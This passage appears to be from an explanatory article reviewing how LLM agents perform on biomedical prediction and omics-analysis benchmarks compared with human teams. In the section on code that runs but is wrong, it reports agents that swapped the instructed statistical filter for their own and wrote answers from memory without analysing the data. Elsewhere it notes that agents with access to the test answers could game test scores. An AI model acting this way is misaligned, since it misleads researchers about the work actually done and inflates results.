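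In one run, the agent had to predict whether two RNA molecules bind to each other. It started with logistic regression, then tried decision trees and neural networks. Later it built a grid showing which letters of the two molecules could pair up. Human experts had used a similar grid for this problem, but nobody had given the agent the idea. Its final model combined five groups of earlier ones and scored 0.88 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.86 for the best human model.

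### What the loop can and can't repair

Martinek and colleagues also asked the same LLM, OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, for a single answer to each task, much as in the 2026 study. The table shows how often each method produced predictions, and what share of human solutions it beat when it did:

| Field | One answer: finished | One answer: human solutions beaten | Agent: finished | Agent: human solutions beaten |
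|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein engineering | 56% | 6% | 100% | 76% |
| Drug discovery | 48% | 10% | 100% | 34% |
| Gene regulation | 80% | 22% | 100% | 60% |

An LLM much newer than any in the 2026 study still failed about four times in ten when it was allowed only one answer, so many of the failures in that study probably came from the rule against retries, not only from the age of the LLMs.

Most of the crashes that Sarwal and colleagues describe would be easy for an agent to fix. If a package doesn't exist, the agent can identify it from the error message and choose another. If a program refers to a column that isn't there, the agent can print the real column names. It can also open a GEO file to find the sample descriptions.

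An agent could also have improved some of the study's weaker models. On the blood task, it could have compared several methods on held-out samples and might have found one closer to the winning team's ridge regression.

Retrying can't add information to the data, however. On the preterm task, even the winning human team had an AUROC of only 0.68. With a signal this weak, an agent may also choose a model that scored well by luck. Martinek and colleagues' best runs averaged 18 rounds. Suppose an agent tried 18 models on the preterm task, all with a true AUROC of 0.57, and compared them on a validation group the size of the competition's test set. If luck alone gives their scores a standard deviation of 0.03 (the guess used earlier for the human teams), the best of the 18 would score about 0.62. On new women, its score would fall back to about 0.57.

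Martinek and colleagues checked whether better validation scores came with better test scores. They usually did, with a median correlation of 0.96 across all runs. But in the weakest 15% of runs the median was only 0.59, so the validation score was least helpful when the agent was doing badly.

### Agents against people

Martinek and colleagues ran their agent three times on each of 20 datasets. The best of the three runs beat the best published human model on 11 datasets and tied it on another. This count depends on picking the best run after seeing the test scores, and only 19 of the 60 individual runs set a new record. On one protein dataset, the three runs scored about 0.25, 0.50 and 0.93, while the best human model scored 0.75.

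A team of agents has done better than a single one. Gao, Fang and Zitnik (2026), in *AutoScientists*, used nine agents that proposed experiments, criticised each other's proposals and kept a shared list of dead ends. They tested the team on BioML-bench, a set of 24 biomedical prediction tasks with leaderboards of human entries. On average, it ranked above 74% of those entries, the highest score reported so far. The table compares it with Biomni, an agent from Stanford University:

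| Field | Tasks | Human entries beaten by AutoScientists | Human entries beaten by Biomni |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protein engineering | 6 | 97% | 94% |
| Single-cell data | 5 | 88% | 78% |
| Drug discovery | 9 | 65% | 48% |
| Medical imaging | 4 | 46% | 19% |

The protein results are the least certain, because the benchmark scores those tasks by cross-validation instead of on a hidden test set. The table also shows that an agent's rating depends heavily on which tasks it is given. Moran's *AI co-scientist performs biomedical research 'at expert level' in less time* covers a paper about Biomni in the journal *Science*, but Biomni beat fewer than one in five human entries on the imaging tasks.

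Google's system instead uses a "tree search", in which an LLM repeatedly rewrites a program to raise its score (Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2025, *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software*). The system saves every version, so it can return to an earlier one when a series of changes stops improving the score. On a set of practice competitions, this repeated revision scored higher than the best of 1,000 separate answers from an LLM.

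One of their tests was to merge measurements of single cells from different laboratories without losing real biological differences, much the same problem the organisers of the bacterial competition faced. The system produced 87 methods, and 40 of them beat every published method on a public leaderboard. The best combined two existing methods and scored 14% higher than the best published one. The researchers developed the methods on a separate dataset, which makes the result more convincing.

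They also had the system forecast COVID-19 hospital admissions in the United States. Its average error score (lower is better) was 26, compared with 29 for the official forecast, which combines the predictions of many expert teams. But the human teams made their forecasts week by week during the season, while the researchers ran their system afterwards, on data as they stood in May 2025. Those data may have included corrections that the teams didn't have.

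All these comparisons use human results that were already public, so the LLMs may have read about the winning methods. A live competition would avoid this problem. NYU Langone Health held a DREAMx challenge on predicting disease risk from genes, led by Gustavo Stolovitzky, a co-author of the 2026 study. Its announcement describes 33 teams but doesn't mention any AI agents. Other organisers have started to include them. MLGenX's *BioReasoning Challenge 2026* (2026) invited LLMs and agents to predict how cells respond when researchers alter their genes. *AgentDS Technical Report* (2026) describes a data science competition whose organisers added AI-only entries to the human ranking, although they ran those entries after the competition closed.

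### Whole studies

A prediction task gives an agent a score to improve. Agents are much less reliable at most research, which is a long series of steps with no score.

In *BixBench3*, Koch, Wassie and colleagues (2026) gave 13 LLMs the raw data from 20 published studies, along with the research aim and instructions on methods. The LLMs had to produce 138 results, such as tables of gene activity, and software compared these with the published results. The best LLM, OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol, scored 0.48, meaning that about half of its results were close enough to support the same biological interpretation. Kimi K3 scored 0.47. On studies with more than 100 gigabytes of data, the average score was 0.10. An average attempt took 6.8 hours and cost $43, and the most expensive cost $525.

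In *OmicsBench*, Shaked and Nagisetty (2026) split 97 analyses into 662 smaller requests and gave them to the agents one at a time. This is closer to how a scientist might work with an assistant. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored highest, at 0.57. Its score rose to 0.67 when the software flagged its wrong answers and let it try again. Newer LLMs have come out since both tests, so current scores are probably higher.

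Agents do much better on short questions. *Bioinfoysis Technical Report* (2026) describes an agent that correctly answered 169 of the 205 questions (82%) in the original BixBench, which asks for single results from biological data. Koch and colleagues note that LLMs still found tasks of this size challenging a year earlier.

### Can people who don't program get sound results?

People with no experience of programming, machine learning or biomedicine can probably use AI to build a model for a simple prediction task. Martinek and colleagues designed their system for such users, and all 60 of its runs produced a working model, compared with only 21 of 64 attempts in the UCSF and Wayne State study. Some evidence also suggests that such models work on new patients. In *An open agentic AI co-scientist for clinical and biomedical discovery*, Roberts, Abrams and colleagues (2026) report that their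 agent built a model from blood proteins that predicted survival in patients whose data were not used to build it.

But people still have to prepare the data. Martinek and colleagues' system accepts only a plain table with the answers in one column. For the bacterial competition, specialists first had to merge nine studies.

Larger projects also need someone who can choose the methods. The instructions in BixBench3 specified the software, settings and filtering rules for each analysis. Koch and colleagues point out that a good score therefore shows an agent can carry out a plan, but not that it can decide what is worth analysing.

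Expert guidance can improve even a prediction model. *Human-Guided Agentic AI for Multimodal Clinical Prediction* (2026) describes an entry in the AgentDS competition in which people directed an agent on three hospital tasks:

| Task | Measure | Agent alone | With human guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readmission | F1 (higher is better) | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Cost of emergency care | Average error | $467 | $459 |
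| Discharge | F1 (higher is better) | 0.49 | 0.73 |

F1 combines the share of cases a model finds with the share of its positive predictions that are correct. The guided versions finished between third and sixth. The gains may overstate the value of guidance because the "agent alone" figures come from simple first versions. The first version for the discharge task used only two measurements, and an agent left to continue might have added more on its own.

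Beginners may struggle most to tell a good result from a bad one. Someone who ran the protein task once and got the model that scored 0.25 would still have a working program and a neat report. Martinek and colleagues tested their system on benchmark datasets, not with beginners, so they don't show whether a beginner would notice that the result was bad.

### Code that runs but is wrong

Agents fix most crashes, so a larger share of the remaining errors will produce no error message. Shaked and Nagisetty examined failed answers and found that the most common problem was a list of results far too long or too short. Some agents replaced the statistical filter in the instructions with one of their own. Others wrote whole answers from memory without analysing the data.

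Telling an agent that its answer is wrong helps only a little. Depending on the LLM, agents answered 15% to 24% of the requests acceptably on the first try and 22% to 34% within three tries. In real research, there is usually no answer key to show that an answer is wrong.

Other tests found similar weaknesses. According to *BioAgent Bench* (2026), leading agents usually complete standard analyses, but they can choose files carelessly and do little to check that their input makes sense. *BiomniBench* grades each step of the work instead of only the result, because an agent can reach the right answer through faulty reasoning or memory.

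#### Data leakage

Choosing the most promising measurements before setting aside a test set can inflate a score enormously, as a small example shows.

A hypothetical study has ten women, five of whom delivered preterm, and 1,000 measurements of each woman. A coin toss decides whether each value is high or low, so no measurement is related to preterm birth. A measurement "fits" a woman if it is high and she delivered preterm, or low and she delivered at term. The chance that a measurement fits at least nine of the ten women is 11 in 1,024, so about 11 of the 1,000 will do so by accident.

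| | Choose, then split | Split, then choose |
|---|---|---|
| Women used to choose measurements | All ten | Five training women |
| Measurements chosen | About 11, which fit at least nine women | About 31, which fit all five |
| Average accuracy on the five test women | About 91% | 50% |

The first method seems to find an excellent test for preterm birth, but only because the researcher chose the measurements using the same women later used to test them. The second method correctly shows that the measurements do not predict preterm birth.

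The same rule applies to any step that learns from the data. In their study of 43 Mexican women, Ruhle and colleagues even recalculated the scaling of the bacterial data each time they changed the training group. They also kept all of a woman's samples on the same side of each split.

The successful programs in the 2026 study had no leakage, which is reassuring, but the two best placenta programs used ridge regression on all the methylation sites, so they had no selection step where leakage could occur. A more complex program would have more opportunities for leakage.

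Agents also create a new risk, because an agent with access to the test answers could keep changing its model until its test score improved. The human teams used the leaderboard in a similar way, but they were limited to five attempts. The programs in the 2026 study also had access to the test answers, but this did little harm because the LLM never saw the score and couldn't revise its program.

Similarly, when agents in OmicsBench could retry multiple-choice questions, they tended to guess until they ran out of options, so Shaked and Nagisetty left those questions out of their analysis of retries.

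The best protection is to keep the test answers where the agent can't reach them and have separate software calculate the score. Martinek and colleagues recommend both as standard practice. They think the main danger is that badly designed agents will flood the field with inflated results, not that agents will fail to produce models.

### When everyone uses the same method

Sarwal and colleagues see one advantage in LLMs producing identical models, because standard code is easier to reproduce. But a competition would then reveal less about which methods work.

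A competition would also lose the benefit of combining entries. If *n* models have errors of the same size, and the correlation between any two models' errors is ρ, then

RMSE of the average = RMSE of one model × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

The three AI-written blood programs each had an RMSE of 5.4 weeks. If their errors had a correlation of 0.5, averaging their predictions would have reduced the RMSE to 4.4 weeks, slightly better than the winning team's 4.5. With identical predictions, ρ is 1 and the average is no better than a single program. (A correlation of 0.5 is probably optimistic, because all the models would have had to work with the same limited information in the blood.)

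People also converge on the same methods. The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge, run by the Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, asked teams to predict how three unfamiliar cell types would respond when researchers reduced the activity of particular genes. DeepTech深科技's *Arc虚拟细胞大赛出结果了，前七名都用真实实验找答案* (2026) reports that the top five teams all started from real experiments on other cells and adjusted the results. Teams ranked second to seventh finished within 0.02 points of each other.

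The leading models also overestimated how similarly different types of cell would respond. They predicted a similarity of 0.77 to 0.89, but the measured figure was only 0.55. Because they all made this mistake, their ranking couldn't reveal it. The organisers found it only by comparing the predictions with the measurements.

The scoring rule can add to the problem. After the 2025 contest, Arc Institute warned in *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (2026) that a narrow score encourages teams to focus on the score instead of the biology. The organisers therefore ranked the 2026 entries on six measures.

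Agents may be less uniform than single-shot programs because they try many methods. Martinek and colleagues counted 364 rounds in their best runs and found methods ranging from linear regression to large neural networks. But none of their drug discovery runs tried graph neural networks, which treat a molecule as a set of linked atoms and are common among the leading human entries. Drug discovery was also the agent's weakest field, with new records on only two of nine datasets. If many teams relied on this agent, they could all miss the same useful method.

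### Privacy

An agent usually has to read the data and its programs' output, while an LLM that only writes code does not. An online agent may therefore send patients' information to the company that runs the LLM. Removing names may not be enough to protect patients' privacy, because genetic data can identify a person.

Running the LLM locally avoids this, but the small local LLMs in the study completed none of the tasks. Larger ones have since come closer to the best LLMs. GLM 5.2, an open-weight LLM that an institution can run on its own servers, scored 0.46 in BixBench3, where the best score was 0.48. It needs far more computing power than an ordinary desktop computer has, so it suits a large hospital or university better than a small research group. An institution can also keep the data on a secure platform and have analysts work there, as NYU Langone Health did for its DREAMx teams with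 the records of nearly 20,000 patients.
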